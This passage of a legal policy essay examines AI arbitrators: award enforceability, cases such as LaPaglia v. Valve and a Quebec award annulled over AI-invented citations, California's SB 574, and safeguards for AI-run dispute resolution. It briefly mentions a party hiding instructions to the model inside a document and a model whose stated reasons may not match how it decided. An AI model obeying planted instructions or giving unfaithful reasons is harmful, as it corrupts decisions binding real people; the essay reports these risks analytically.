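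Claimants can answer that companies chose one-by-one arbitration because they expected almost nobody to use it. Alsup thought DoorDash never imagined that so many couriers would. Fee pressure was a crude substitute for the class action, but it got Uber drivers $146 million. Without it, and with class actions still banned, companies would again face only customers who notice the harm, know they can claim and bother to do so. If 10,000 people lost $30 each and 200 of them filed, a perfectly accurate AI arbitrator would make the company pay $6,000 and let it keep $294,000.

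The companies are right about the claims people file, since cheap, accurate decisions would be fairer than paying people according to how much their claims cost to hear. But the claimants are right about the claims people never file, because harms too small or too hidden for individuals to pursue would still need another remedy. A company that kept its class-action ban and also gained a $25 arbitrator would escape both class actions and mass-arbitration fees, which have made small claims expensive to ignore.

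## Will courts and lawmakers let an AI's award stand?

A $25 AI arbitrator is useful to a company only if courts enforce its awards. A customer who loses and thinks the result is wrong has to persuade a judge to set the award aside, and US law is designed to make that difficult.

### The grounds for overturning an award

The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) lists four grounds on which a court can vacate an award. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that the list is complete and that the parties can't add to it in their contract. The table shows how a customer like Dana might try to use each ground against an AI award.

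| Ground in the FAA | Possible use against an AI award |
|---|---|
| The winner got the award by corruption, fraud or undue means | The shop hid instructions to the model in a document |
| An arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial | Nobody disclosed that the shop's business partner made the model |
| An arbitrator refused to hear important evidence, or misbehaved in another way that harmed a party | The software skipped her screenshot and the human arbitrator never opened it |
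| The arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award | The contract promised a human arbitrator and software made the decision |

An ordinary mistake about the law isn't on the list. *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the order from the US District Court for the Southern District of California that ended the Valve dispute, describes a court's review of an award as "both limited and highly deferential". In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, a judge can also overturn an award that is "completely irrational" or shows "manifest disregard of the law". The loser has to prove the grounds for overturning the award and give notice of the challenge within three months.

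Manifest disregard normally means the arbitrator knew the law and ignored it. An arbitrator who relies on a case that software invented has made a different kind of mistake, because he thought the case was real. Horton told Bloomberg Government that he doubts an invented citation alone would overturn an award.

The usual defence of this rule is that the parties bargained for the arbitrator's judgment, and that arbitration would become just the first stage of a lawsuit if courts corrected every error. This defence is persuasive for two businesses that picked their arbitrator together, but less so for Dana, who didn't pick hers. The rule also matters more when one model decides thousands of cases, because the model could misread consumer law the same way in all of them, and no court would normally correct it.

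### Does the act cover a machine?

The Federal Arbitration Act never defines arbitration, so scholars disagree about whether it applies when no human decides. In *Stranger Disputes*, Szalai (2024) concludes from the act's text, history and policy that it does. On his reading, courts should treat an agreement to use an AI arbitrator as binding and the arbitrator's award as final. But he thinks AI arbitrators are unsuitable for consumer and workplace disputes, and warns that companies could easily rewrite their contracts to require them.

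Horton reaches the opposite conclusion about the law. The FAA requires courts to enforce an agreement to settle a dispute "by arbitration", and he argues that in 1925 this meant a decision by a person. If he is right, federal law does not require courts to enforce an agreement to use an AI, and each state could choose whether to allow it. He prefers this to a nationwide ban or full protection under the FAA.

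Horton expects the question to come up because the main objections to AI judges are weaker in arbitration. A court that can't explain its decision may violate due process, but arbitration is already private, and arbitrators often give no reasons for their awards. He adds that prediction software works best on simple disputes about debts or whether a worker is an employee, which companies routinely send to arbitration.

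Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the act basically tells courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms, which might include a term choosing an AI. But she questions whether an award is enforceable if no human signs off on it.

*Yellow alert for arbitration*, a post on the legal blog Letters Blogatory, argues more broadly that humans make law for humans, so it may not make sense to call anything else a judge or an arbitrator. It also quotes the paper behind Arbitrus.ai, which concedes that arbitration is largely designed for the consumer to lose and promises that with its product "you just lose faster and more transparently". The post does not object to software that helps a human arbitrator.

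A court would probably want an argument more specific to the statute, and Horton provides one. The grounds for overturning awards also help him a little, since they include corruption and misbehaviour, which are things people do, though a judge could apply those words to the people who run the software. Szalai can point to decades in which the Supreme Court read the statute broadly. But the Court has recently relied more on the statute's text than on a general policy in favour of arbitration, which may improve Horton's chances. The Ninth Circuit also looked to what arbitration meant in 1925 when it rejected New Era's mass procedure in *Heckman*.

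If Horton is right, a company that replaced its human arbitrators with an AI would lose the FAA's protection for its arbitration clause. In California, it could also lose its class-action ban. That gives companies a strong reason to keep having a human sign each award, even if that person hardly reads the draft.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia buys computer games on Steam, Valve's online store. In October 2023 he filed a claim with the AAA, alleging that Valve's illegal monopoly had cost him about $3,267 in higher prices. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim and those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024, then ruled against him.

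In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, Morrow (2025) set out LaPaglia's reasons for thinking that ChatGPT had decided the case. The hearing transcript ran to 2,000 pages, but the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year. He had told the parties that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos. During a break, he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write a short article about his aviation club. The award gave the children's game Roblox as an example of a platform succeeding with more mature content such as horror. Morrow said that this was untrue and that nobody had mentioned it in the case. A law clerk gave ChatGPT the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the writing suggested AI involvement.

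Valve called it conjecture that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. According to Esports Legal News (2025), the company argued that he might have used a template or worked hard over the holidays. It also said that LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration had been in trouble over AI-generated text in a related matter. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the allegation weak partly because it relies on ChatGPT's answer about who wrote the award.

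That criticism is fair, since a chatbot is a poor judge of whether AI wrote a text. The Roblox sentence is better evidence, because it added something to the award from outside the case file that LaPaglia had no chance to answer. But the arbitrator could have learned it from his own reading, in which case the complaint would have nothing to do with AI.

LaPaglia argued that the contract gave the dispute to "a neutral arbitrator" who had to supply a written decision with reasons, so an arbitrator who left that work to ChatGPT had exceeded his powers. He also complained that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent and refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share.

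The judge never ruled on the merits of LaPaglia's request to overturn the award. The FAA sets out what courts can do with an award, but it doesn't give federal courts the power to hear the case. LaPaglia's underlying claim involved federal antitrust law, which would normally let him sue in federal court. But under *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), a federal judge deciding whether the court has the power to hear a request to overturn an award can look only at the request itself, not at the dispute behind it.

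The remaining route requires the parties to be from different states and more than $75,000 to be at stake. The award gave LaPaglia no money. Even tripled, as antitrust law allows, his losses came to $9,800.16, so he would have needed about $65,200 in lawyers' fees to exceed the threshold. In his petition, he claimed that the fees were high enough but gave no figure.

By then Valve had asked a state court in Washington, where it is based, to confirm the award. It filed that request in February 2025, six weeks before LaPaglia filed his challenge, and says the court confirmed the award on 30 June. State courts can hear challenges over small sums, so a customer like Dana would usually have to go to one. But a company with lawyers on hand can file first, while the customer is still looking for a lawyer.

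No later American challenge seems to have produced a ruling on whether an arbitrator's use of AI can invalidate an award.

### An award built on invented cases

A Canadian court answered the question in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, on 22 April 2026. Osman, a company that houses adults in care, said a public health authority in Montreal owed it C$1,225,000. Osman's contract, negotiated by an association called ARIHQ, gave it 90 days to send written notice of any disagreement. ARIHQ sent the notice almost three years after the authority refused to pay, and in August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

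The arbitrator's analysis cited six authorities. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, five of them didn't exist: three court cases, an arbitration award and an academic article. The sixth was a real tribunal decision that didn't support his point.

Osman and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award, arguing that the 90-day limit was unlawful because it was shorter than the three years the law allows for bringing a claim. The court held that an arbitrator's error of law isn't a reason to annul an award, even on a matter of public policy, and that the 90-day limit was valid anyway.

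They also argued that the arbitrator had handed part of his decision to AI, and on this they won. The court held that arbitrators can't delegate their authority, including the responsibility for writing their reasons. It gave three reasons:

- Parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and experience, so they are entitled to that person's decision.
- Writing out reasons makes an arbitrator consider the issues properly and helps the public trust the result.
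- An arbitrator's deliberations are secret so that the award reflects the arbitrator's own opinion.

Arbitrators can still use researchers, clerks and translators, and can test ideas on colleagues, but they cannot let someone or something else take over the reasoning and writing. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports that the award appears to be the first drafted by AI that a state court has set aside, and that the court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

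The court had already said the deadline was valid, so a new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. The ruling protects how an arbitrator reaches a decision, even when the result might have been right. The court also said it could let an award stand if the breach could not reasonably have affected the outcome. These positions are a little hard to reconcile here, but the court said the invented sources were central to the arbitrator's reasoning, so nobody could tell what he would have decided without them.

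The court didn't ban AI. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) quotes its statement that not every award that "uses artificial intelligence as a drafting tool should suffer the same fate". Whether an award stands depends on how serious the breach was and what effect it had.

The ruling also leaves open a question raised by Law360, which is how anyone could tell that an arbitrator relied too heavily on AI if the award contained no invented sources. The Quebec arbitrator's reliance was evident because every authority was fake or irrelevant. If he had used better software, or spent an hour finding and replacing the bad citations, the AI could have done just as much of the deciding and the award would probably have survived. As models invent fewer cases, this kind of evidence will become rarer.

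It is also unclear how the ruling would apply to the AAA's AI Arbitrator, which drafts the whole award. The parties agree to use that tool, so they get the process they chose. But the court's point about written reasons doesn't depend on consent, so it would matter whether the human arbitrator had really worked through the draft. The parties can't see whether that happened.

An American court might have reached a different result on the same facts. Quebec law lets a court annul an award when the arbitrator didn't follow the agreed procedure. The FAA doesn't list that ground, so Osman would have had to show that the arbitrator exceeded his powers.

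### What the guidelines ask of arbitrators

Professional bodies have tried to limit how much arbitrators rely on AI. The Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC) says in its 2024 guidelines that arbitrators must not delegate their decisions to AI and must analyse the facts, law and evidence themselves. If they want to rely on AI-generated information from outside the case file, they must tell the parties beforehand and, where practical, let them comment. They also can't assume that a source exists if the AI tool gives no reference that anyone can check.

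In its 2025 guideline, London's Chartered Institute of Arbitrators encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using AI and to refrain if the parties disagree about it. According to Bloomberg Government's summary, the AAA's guidance requires independent judgment, checks against trusted sources, and disclosure to the parties.

These rules would have prevented most of what went wrong in Quebec. They also address the Roblox problem. If AI supplied the claim and the arbitrator had disclosed that, LaPaglia could have objected to it before the award. But guidelines generally apply only if the parties or the provider adopt them, and a breach isn't in itself a ground for overturning an award under the FAA. The arbitrators most likely to rely too heavily on AI are probably also the least likely to disclose it.

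Independent analysis also takes time. An arbitrator who reads only the software's summary of Dana's file can't know whether it left out her screenshot. Reading the file itself would be easy in a case like hers, but in a construction dispute with hundreds of exhibits it would use up much of the time the software saves.

### California's ban

California has now written part of these guidelines into law. On 29 January 2026 the state senate passed SB 574, a bill by Senator Thomas Umberg, with no votes against. Several of its rules for arbitrators closely followed the wording of the SVAMC and Chartered Institute guidelines. In April, Puri (2026), a mediator and former judge, warned in *AI in ADR* that the bill would make the AAA's AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in California. One clause told arbitrators to avoid delegating to generative AI any task that could influence a procedural or substantive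 decision, and drafting an award could do so.

The AAA opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. It said that well-intentioned safeguards could get in the way of useful new technology, in a letter reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). The assembly then passed a shorter version 75–0, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The governor's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), mentions the law's limits on lawyers but not those on arbitrators.

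The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. It also bars them from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so these rules should apply from the start of 2027.

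The lawmakers removed the clause that worried Puri, along with duties to do an independent analysis, to distrust sources that nobody can verify, and to take responsibility for the whole award. The AAA can now argue that its tool is legal because lawmakers considered and dropped a ban on influential AI drafts. But the words "any part" are broad, and the Quebec court treated writing the reasons as part of deciding. The AI Arbitrator analyses each issue and proposes a winner before the human arbitrator has given a view, which looks a lot like part of a decision-making process. The law has no exception for parties who agree to use AI.

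The law also has gaps. It covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or similar content. A human arbitrator might therefore comply while letting prediction models like those in Arbitrus.ai pick the winner, as long as the arbitrator wrote the reasons personally. And if a contract names software as the arbitrator, a company could argue that no arbitrator has delegated anything. A judge might well reject that argument as contrary to the law's purpose, but the text doesn't rule it out.

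The law doesn't specify what happens to an award that breaks these rules. A losing party would presumably argue that the arbitrator exceeded their powers, which is also a ground for overturning awards under California's own arbitration law. The State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers, must also set up a way to handle complaints about the arbitration providers and arbitrators it certifies. It can publish the names of those that break the ethical rules, but certification is voluntary.

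### Can a state forbid it?

Companies could challenge California's SB 574 by arguing that the FAA overrides, or preempts, it. If two parties agree that an AI will draft the award, the law could stop them from getting what they agreed to. Business Law Today's *California’s S.B. 82 Narrows Reach of Consumer Arbitration Agreements* explains that courts routinely strike down state laws that target arbitration unfairly or treat arbitration agreements differently from other contracts. The Ninth Circuit did this to A.B. 51, an earlier California law that barred employers from requiring workers to sign arbitration agreements.

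Horton told Bloomberg Government that a blanket ban on AI in arbitration risks preemption unless the Supreme Court decides that the FAA itself rules out automation. The court currently bars state policies that interfere with the "fundamental attributes" of arbitration, and companies would argue that those attributes include speed, low cost and the freedom to choose a procedure.

California can reasonably reply that states already regulate arbitrators' ethics, and that SB 574 doesn't stop anyone from arbitrating or make arbitration agreements harder to enforce. It requires a human arbitrator to decide the case, as human arbitrators did in 1925. In 2025, the California Supreme Court also upheld the state's law on late arbitration fees, even though that law applies only to arbitration.

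If Horton is right that "arbitration" in the FAA means only decisions by people, states are free to ban fully automated arbitration. But California's SB 574 mainly regulates human arbitrators who use AI, and the FAA covers those cases under any reading. The federal challenge to SB 574 is therefore strongest where the law's prohibition is clearest. Courts could strike down the rule for AI-assisted awards while leaving states free to refuse awards that no human made.

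### Europe

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI used in arbitration instead of forbidding it. The Act's high-risk systems include AI that helps apply the law to the facts in an arbitration. According to Akin, most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the developer, which has to manage risks, use good-quality data and meet standards of accuracy and transparency. An organisation that uses such a system has to follow the developer's instructions on human oversight, monitor how the system works, keep logs and report serious incidents.

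An arbitration provider that built and ran its own tool would probably have both sets of duties. The logs could help a losing party by showing how long the human arbitrator spent on a draft and what changed, but the act doesn't automatically entitle the party to see them. Software that only sorts documents may fall outside the high-risk rules, because the act exempts some narrow procedural and preparatory tasks.

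The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so a provider planning a European launch should check which date is in force.

European consumer law is a bigger obstacle for a shop that wants to send its customers to an AI arbitrator. A 1993 directive on unfair contract terms lists, among terms that may be unfair, those requiring consumers to take disputes exclusively to arbitration not covered by legal provisions. Under a 2013 directive, an agreement to use an out-of-court dispute body doesn't bind a consumer who made it before the dispute arose if it would take away the consumer's right to sue.

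European courts also look more closely at the clause after an award. Elisa Mostaza Claro, a mobile-phone customer in Spain, lost an arbitration without ever objecting to the arbitration clause. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2006 that a national court asked to annul the award still had to consider whether the clause was unfair. If Dana lived in France, ticking a box at checkout would probably not bind her to arbitration. The shop would have to persuade her to accept an AI arbitrator after the chatbot had misled her, when she could compare that with going to court.

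### Collecting in another country

An award sometimes has to be enforced abroad. Under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitration awards from other countries unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Suppose an Ohio company wins an AI-run arbitration against a software firm in Montreal, and all the firm's money is in Quebec. The firm could ask a Quebec court to refuse enforcement.

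The losing party might argue that the arbitration didn't follow the agreed procedure. The convention has an exception for this, which, according to Wolters Kluwer, closely resembles the rule the Quebec court applied in the ARIHQ case. Courts usually look for a serious defect or a sign that the defect affected the result. The argument would be strong if the contract promised an arbitrator and software decided the case. But if the contract clearly chose an AI, the procedure was the one the parties had agreed to.

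The firm would then need another objection, and Akin identifies two that a party might raise even against the AAA's tool, where a human signs the award. One is that the convention refers to awards "made by arbitrators", and the other is that enforcing the award would violate the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect. The convention also covers awards made by permanent arbitral bodies, which might help a company that runs an AI arbitrator under its own name, though its drafters presumably meant bodies staffed by people.

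Akin thinks a human signature lowers these risks but may not remove them. Public policy varies by country, so an AI award enforced in one country could be unenforceable in another. Akin therefore advises parties to work out where they might have to collect, and to check the law on AI there, before they agree to use the tool.

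## What would an AI-run system need for both sides to accept it?

A court can enforce an award that the loser thinks is a sham, so people might reject AI arbitrators even if the law allows them. Consumer arbitration already has fairness standards, and several other bodies have years of experience with small disputes between individuals and large organisations. All of these use human decision-makers, but their records are a good guide to what an AI-run system would need.

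### The Consumer Due Process Protocol

In 1997 the AAA set up a committee to write standards for consumer disputes. The committee's Consumer Due Process Protocol has 15 principles. Many concern practical matters such as reasonable cost, a convenient location, time limits, the right to bring a representative and the right to use small claims court. The principles about the decision itself would be harder for an AI-run system to meet.

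| Subject | What the protocol asks for | How AI could strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the arbitrator | An equal voice for both sides | A contract that names a model leaves the choice to the company |
| Competence | Qualified arbitrators, with the provider responsible for standards | A new version of a model may decide differently |
| Hearing | A chance to be heard, and an arbitrator who can order a face-to-face hearing if a party asks | Software can't meet anyone |
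| Information | An exchange of the material a fair decision needs | The AAA's AI process for businesses has no such stage |
| Award | Brief written reasons if either side asks | The reasons a model gives may not be what produced the result |

*A Guide to Understanding the American Arbitration Association's Consumer Due Process Protocol* (Shoneck and Currie, 2024) gives examples of clauses that fail the AAA's review, including those that let the company alone choose the arbitrator. By that reasoning, a clause that names a particular AI model should fail too.

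The protocol is weaker on consent. It asks companies to give customers clear notice of arbitration, but it accepts agreements made before any dispute. The AAA also reviews only the clause's wording, not whether the customer could have seen it. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), customers may still be able to go to court if the company hasn't registered its clause with the AAA, if the clause breaches the protocol, or if the company refuses to pay its share of the fees. But a company that dislikes these rules can name a different provider.

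### A tribunal, an ombudsman and an appeals centre

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal is a public body that works almost entirely online and decides small claims of up to C$5,000, among other disputes. The two sides first try to negotiate, then a case manager tries to help them agree, and if that fails a tribunal member decides, usually in writing. In 2024, in a case much like Dana's, the tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*).

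The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service handles complaints against banks, insurers and other financial firms. An investigator gives a first answer, and either side can then ask an ombudsman to decide. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the independent bodies that review social media platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act.

| | Civil Resolution Tribunal | Financial Ombudsman Service | Appeals Centre Europe |
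|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to | March 2025 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| New cases | 8,806 | 214,872 | Over 24,000, about half of them eligible |
| Speed | 277 days on average | 46% closed within three months | 65 days on average |
| Who pays | Mostly the government | Mostly financial firms | The platforms |
| Whom a decision binds | Both sides | Both sides, if the customer accepts it | Nobody |

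In a survey reported in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report*, 80% of respondents felt that the tribunal had treated them fairly, but only 51% thought it had handled their dispute in a timely way. Only 487 of the roughly 11,000 people invited replied. The tribunal also sent the survey to people who were still waiting for a final decision, so the 80% is weak evidence of how people feel after losing a contested case.

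The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Annual Report and Accounts for the year ended 31 March 2026* (2026) reports that 59% of customers who complained directly had confidence in the service. The ombudsman surveys people both before and after their cases close, and it notes that the outcome often affects their view. It found for the consumer in only 30% of complaints that year, which arguably makes the 59% more impressive. An arbitration provider that surveyed its customers before the award would probably get a misleadingly high figure.

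Appeals are an even weaker measure of acceptance. In a year when the tribunal made 1,598 final decisions, people asked a court to review its decisions 33 times, a rate of about 2%. Most losers may have accepted the result, but some may not have gone to court because a case can easily cost more than a small claim is worth.

The EU system has had more trouble with companies that don't cooperate. When a user appeals, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the disputed content, and if none arrives within 30 days, it can decide for the user by default. Such defaults made up 72% of the centre's roughly 10,200 decisions, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Its decisions don't bind the platforms, so a user who wins by default may get nothing, and the centre hears from frustrated users every week.

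Compliance depends heavily on the company. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that platforms handled 64.9% of cases in line with the conclusions of User Rights, a German body where two of the paper's authors work. The figure was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms.

Neither the tribunal nor the ombudsman is cheap or especially quick. The tribunal spends C$2,109 on each dispute and the ombudsman £1,175 on each case. The tribunal had 4,589 small claims open in March 2025 and 6,735 according to a monthly count the Civil Resolution Tribunal published in 2026. The tribunal's users complain most about slowness, which is the problem AI would be most likely to fix. The ombudsman gives its staff AI tools for administrative work but doesn't use AI to decide cases. For some common types of complaint, caseworkers instead work through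 a fixed series of questions, which staff say makes them faster and more confident.

### Nine requirements

An AI-run system that both sides could accept would need at least the following.

1. Both sides agree to an AI decision after the dispute arises. People judge a procedure differently once they have been through it, so a box ticked at checkout is poor evidence of what a loser will accept. The price is that either side can refuse. Companies would resist, because they want a cheap way to handle every claim, including the mass filings that Horton identifies as a reason to automate.

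2. The customer gets a real hearing. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a hearing made up at least half of the fairness gap between a human and an algorithm. In a 2024 ruling on one of the tribunal's cases, British Columbia's Supreme Court also held that people without lawyers may need an oral hearing even if they don't ask for one. Twenty minutes with a human arbitrator would cost about $100, and less with software. Providers that sell speed would object, as would companies that don't want to send someone who knows the case.

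3. The company hands over its logs without waiting for a request. Appeals Centre Europe's default decisions show how often a company will send nothing. The system should therefore decide any point that depends on a missing record against the company, and its decisions should be binding, or the penalty means little. Storage is cheap, but removing other people's data from the logs is not. AI companies would resist by citing trade secrets.

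4. The reasons answer the loser's main points. In Henning and Langenbach's study, reasons specific to the person largely closed the fairness gap between automated and human decisions. Eder and colleagues add that good reasons help people decide whether going to court is worthwhile. Writing them costs almost nothing, but checking that they match how the model decided takes repeated runs. Companies may prefer short awards, because the next claimant could quote a detailed one.

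5. Neither side chooses the model. A company that can test models in private will pick or strike them to its advantage, so the provider should exclude models with ties to the respondent and draw at random from the rest. That means testing and maintaining several models. Large companies would lose some predictability, and a vendor hoping for an exclusive contract would lose more.

6. The loser can have a human decide the case afresh, at no cost to the customer. Job seekers valued a human re-review about equally whether the AI made few mistakes or many. EU law already bars platforms from deciding users' complaints solely by automated means, as a question in the European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) points out. A three-hour rehearing would cost about $900 at the AAA's rate, and whoever pays that bill would resist.

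7. The provider publishes its results. The AAA already releases quarterly data on consumer cases, including the company, the arbitrator and the outcome, along with anonymised awards, according to Business Law Today's *Not Your Parents’ Consumer Arbitration*. An AI-run system should add the model version, how often it finds for customers in each type of claim, and how often a human changes the result. The file that Caputo wants government agencies to keep on each AI system, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions, would be a good template. Companies with a recurring fault would have the most to lose.

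8. The provider's income doesn't depend on one side. The National Arbitration Forum collapsed over its alleged ties to the companies that sent it cases. Fees cover only about 4% of the Civil Resolution Tribunal's spending, and the government pays nearly all the rest. A levy on AI companies, due whether or not anyone complains, would be another option. Companies would oppose a levy, taxpayers might oppose a subsidy, and existing providers would lose customers to a public body.

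9. Some cases stay out. These include serious injury, psychological harm, discrimination that shows up only across many people, claims by children, and disputes that turn on an unsettled question of law. The AAA started its own tool on cases with a closed set of documents, as Bridget McCormack, its president at the time, explained in the American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights*. The cost falls on the injured people, who face a slow court case. Companies that prefer to keep such cases private would resist, and some families might too.

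The human rehearing is probably the most important safeguard, because it limits the damage if another one fails. The logs come next, because a human who rehears the case without them would also have to guess.

### Accepting a known margin of error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Probabilistic Dispute Resolution, and the Small-Claims Wasteland*, Zachary Henderson deliberately gives up one of these protections. Because many good claims cost more to pursue than they are worth, he proposes a platform on which both sides voluntarily let an AI settle their dispute, knowing its error rate in advance. In return they get low costs, a final answer and a chance to resolve something they might otherwise drop. He distinguishes this from putting AI into forced arbitration. Because the platform would rest on an ordinary contract, it might not matter whether a court would call the result an award.

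A customer can be better off with an AI that makes more mistakes than a court if using it saves her enough money. Suppose she has a good $3,000 claim and the AI wrongly rejects 10% of good claims. Her claim is worth $2,700 on average if she uses the platform. In small claims court she might have a 95% chance of winning, worth $2,850, but she would lose $400 in wages and travel, leaving her with $2,450, or $250 less than with the AI.

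However, a single error rate doesn't show which side the errors hurt. Suppose the AI decides 1,000 claims, half of them good, and gets 100 wrong. If all 100 mistakes go against customers with good claims, a customer with a good claim has an 80% chance of winning, and her claim is worth $2,400. Court is then slightly better for her, although the advertised error rate is still 10%. The platform would need to publish both the share of good claims it rejects and the share of bad claims it accepts. Both are hard to measure when experts disagree about who should have won.

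The other difficulty is that the ruling is final. Someone who accepts a 10% risk of error in advance has made a fair bargain, but may feel differently when the error happens to them. If the platform offered a human rehearing for a modest extra fee, customers could at least choose whether the AI's ruling was final.

### A $3,000 booking, step by step

Theo, who is from Ireland and lives in Boston, asks an AI agent to book a refundable beach house for a week from "12/7", meaning 12 July. The agent books a nonrefundable house from December 7 for $3,000. The owner refuses a refund, and the company that sells the agent replies that its terms make users responsible for checking their bookings. Theo's claim might go as follows under the nine requirements.

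| By day | What happens | Who acts | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Theo files a short claim, and the provider tells the company to keep its records | Theo, provider | Theo never hears of the service |
| 14 | The company pays, makes an offer or contests the claim | Company | It ignores him |
| 21 | Both sides choose an AI decision | Theo, company | The company refuses because it expects to lose |
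| 31 | The company sends the full log, the agent's instructions and the model version | Company | Records are missing or incomplete |
| 38 | Both sides correct the software's summary of the case | Theo, company | Theo can't follow the log |
| 45 | A 20-minute video hearing, with a human case manager on the call | Both sides, AI | The software mishears him |
| 52 | The AI shows both sides a draft, reads one reply from each and decides | AI, both sides | It gives in to the more persistent side |
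| 66 | The deadline for requesting a human rehearing passes | Loser | Theo gives up too early |
| 80 | A human arbitrator decides afresh, if anyone asked | Arbitrator | The arbitrator copies the AI |

Theo would have an AI decision in just over seven weeks and a human one in under twelve. The tribunal in British Columbia takes 250 days on average to close a small claim, and Shoneck and Currie give a median of 9.6 months for AAA consumer cases that reached an award in 2023.

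The date was ambiguous, so the AI might well decide that Theo was partly to blame for the wrong date. But he also asked for a refundable house, and if the agent had booked one, the mistake would have cost him nothing. If the AI included both points in its award, Theo would probably be satisfied, and the company would have a clear explanation of why its terms didn't protect it.

The log could change this. Suppose it shows that the agent warned Theo that no refundable houses were left and that he typed "fine, go ahead". He has forgotten this, and his phone shows only the final confirmation. He should then probably lose, and he is more likely to accept that if he has seen the message himself than if an award mentions it. If the company can't produce that part of the log, the AI arbitrator should assume that the agent never warned him.

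Two problems need solving before day 21. First, the company may have built its agent on another company's model, in which case that other company holds some of the records. The simplest rule is that the company that sold Theo the agent answers his whole claim and recovers money from its suppliers separately. Second, the company's terms may cap its liability. Under a cap like OpenAI's, Theo might recover only a small part of his $3,000. The consent form should state whether the cap applies, because if it does, Theo might sensibly prefer small claims court.

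### A trial among the losers

No experiment described so far has measured how people react when an AI rules against them in a real dispute with their own money at stake. A provider could run one. After a dispute arises, both sides would agree to random assignment to one of three groups:

- a human arbitrator who works without AI
- an AI draft that a human arbitrator reviews and signs
- an AI decision

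Everyone in the trial would get the same hearing, evidence rules and right to a free rehearing by a new human arbitrator. Otherwise, the results would also reflect differences in procedure.

The main result would be the share of losing customers who accept the award. Rehearing requests are a useful measure because they are free and the provider can count them for every losing customer. Customers could say in a survey three months later whether they think the arbitrator was entitled to decide and whether people should follow the result.

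Suppose 60% of losers accept an AI's decision and 70% accept a human's. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353 losers.

If customers lose 60% of awards and 70% of the losers answer the survey, each group needs about 840 awards, for a total of 2,520. The Civil Resolution Tribunal makes about 1,080 final small-claims decisions a year, so a body of that size would need more than two years even if everyone agreed to take part. If only 4% answered, as in the tribunal's own survey, each group would need about 14,700 awards, so the provider should pay people to answer.

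Even 353 may be too few. The experiments by Chen and colleagues, combined with the federal arbitration study, imply that replacing a human with an AI would lower acceptance by roughly five to eight percentage points. Detecting a gap that small takes about 600 to 1,500 losers in each group. If a provider ran the smaller trial and found no significant difference, it would be overstating its evidence to announce that people accept AI as readily as they accept humans.

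Comparing only losers gives a biased result if the AI rules against customers more often than humans do, because the AI's losers will include people with stronger claims, who have better reasons to be angry. To correct for this, the provider could have both a human and the AI decide every case privately, then issue one of the two decisions at random. Researchers would compare acceptance in the cases where both ruled against the customer. Deciding every case twice is expensive, but it would also show how often humans and the AI disagree.

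The trial should also count customers who refuse to take part, because if only one in five agrees, the results describe people who are already comfortable with AI. It should assess companies separately, since a few of them may account for most of the cases that companies lose. Paying on time without a reminder is probably a better measure of a company's acceptance than what its lawyers would write on a form.

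### What the protections cost

Requiring consent from both sides protects customers, but it also lets a company refuse whenever it expects to lose. Henderson's platform has the same weakness. A company benefits when a valid claim is too expensive to pursue, so it has little reason to join a system that makes the claim cheap to bring. The consent requirement probably also helps explain the slow start of the AAA's AI Arbitrator.

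Voluntary systems tend to be small. Barendrecht (2026), in *Alternative Dispute Resolution*, reports that formal mediation and arbitration conclude only about 1.6% of people's justice problems worldwide. Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up* reports that most people in the EU did not know such bodies existed when Appeals Centre Europe opened in November 2024. The centre received 23 cases on its first day. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users had contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems by February 2026. Platforms overturned about 30% of them. People use the process that is easiest to find, so an AI company would have to offer arbitration inside its product when a customer complains.

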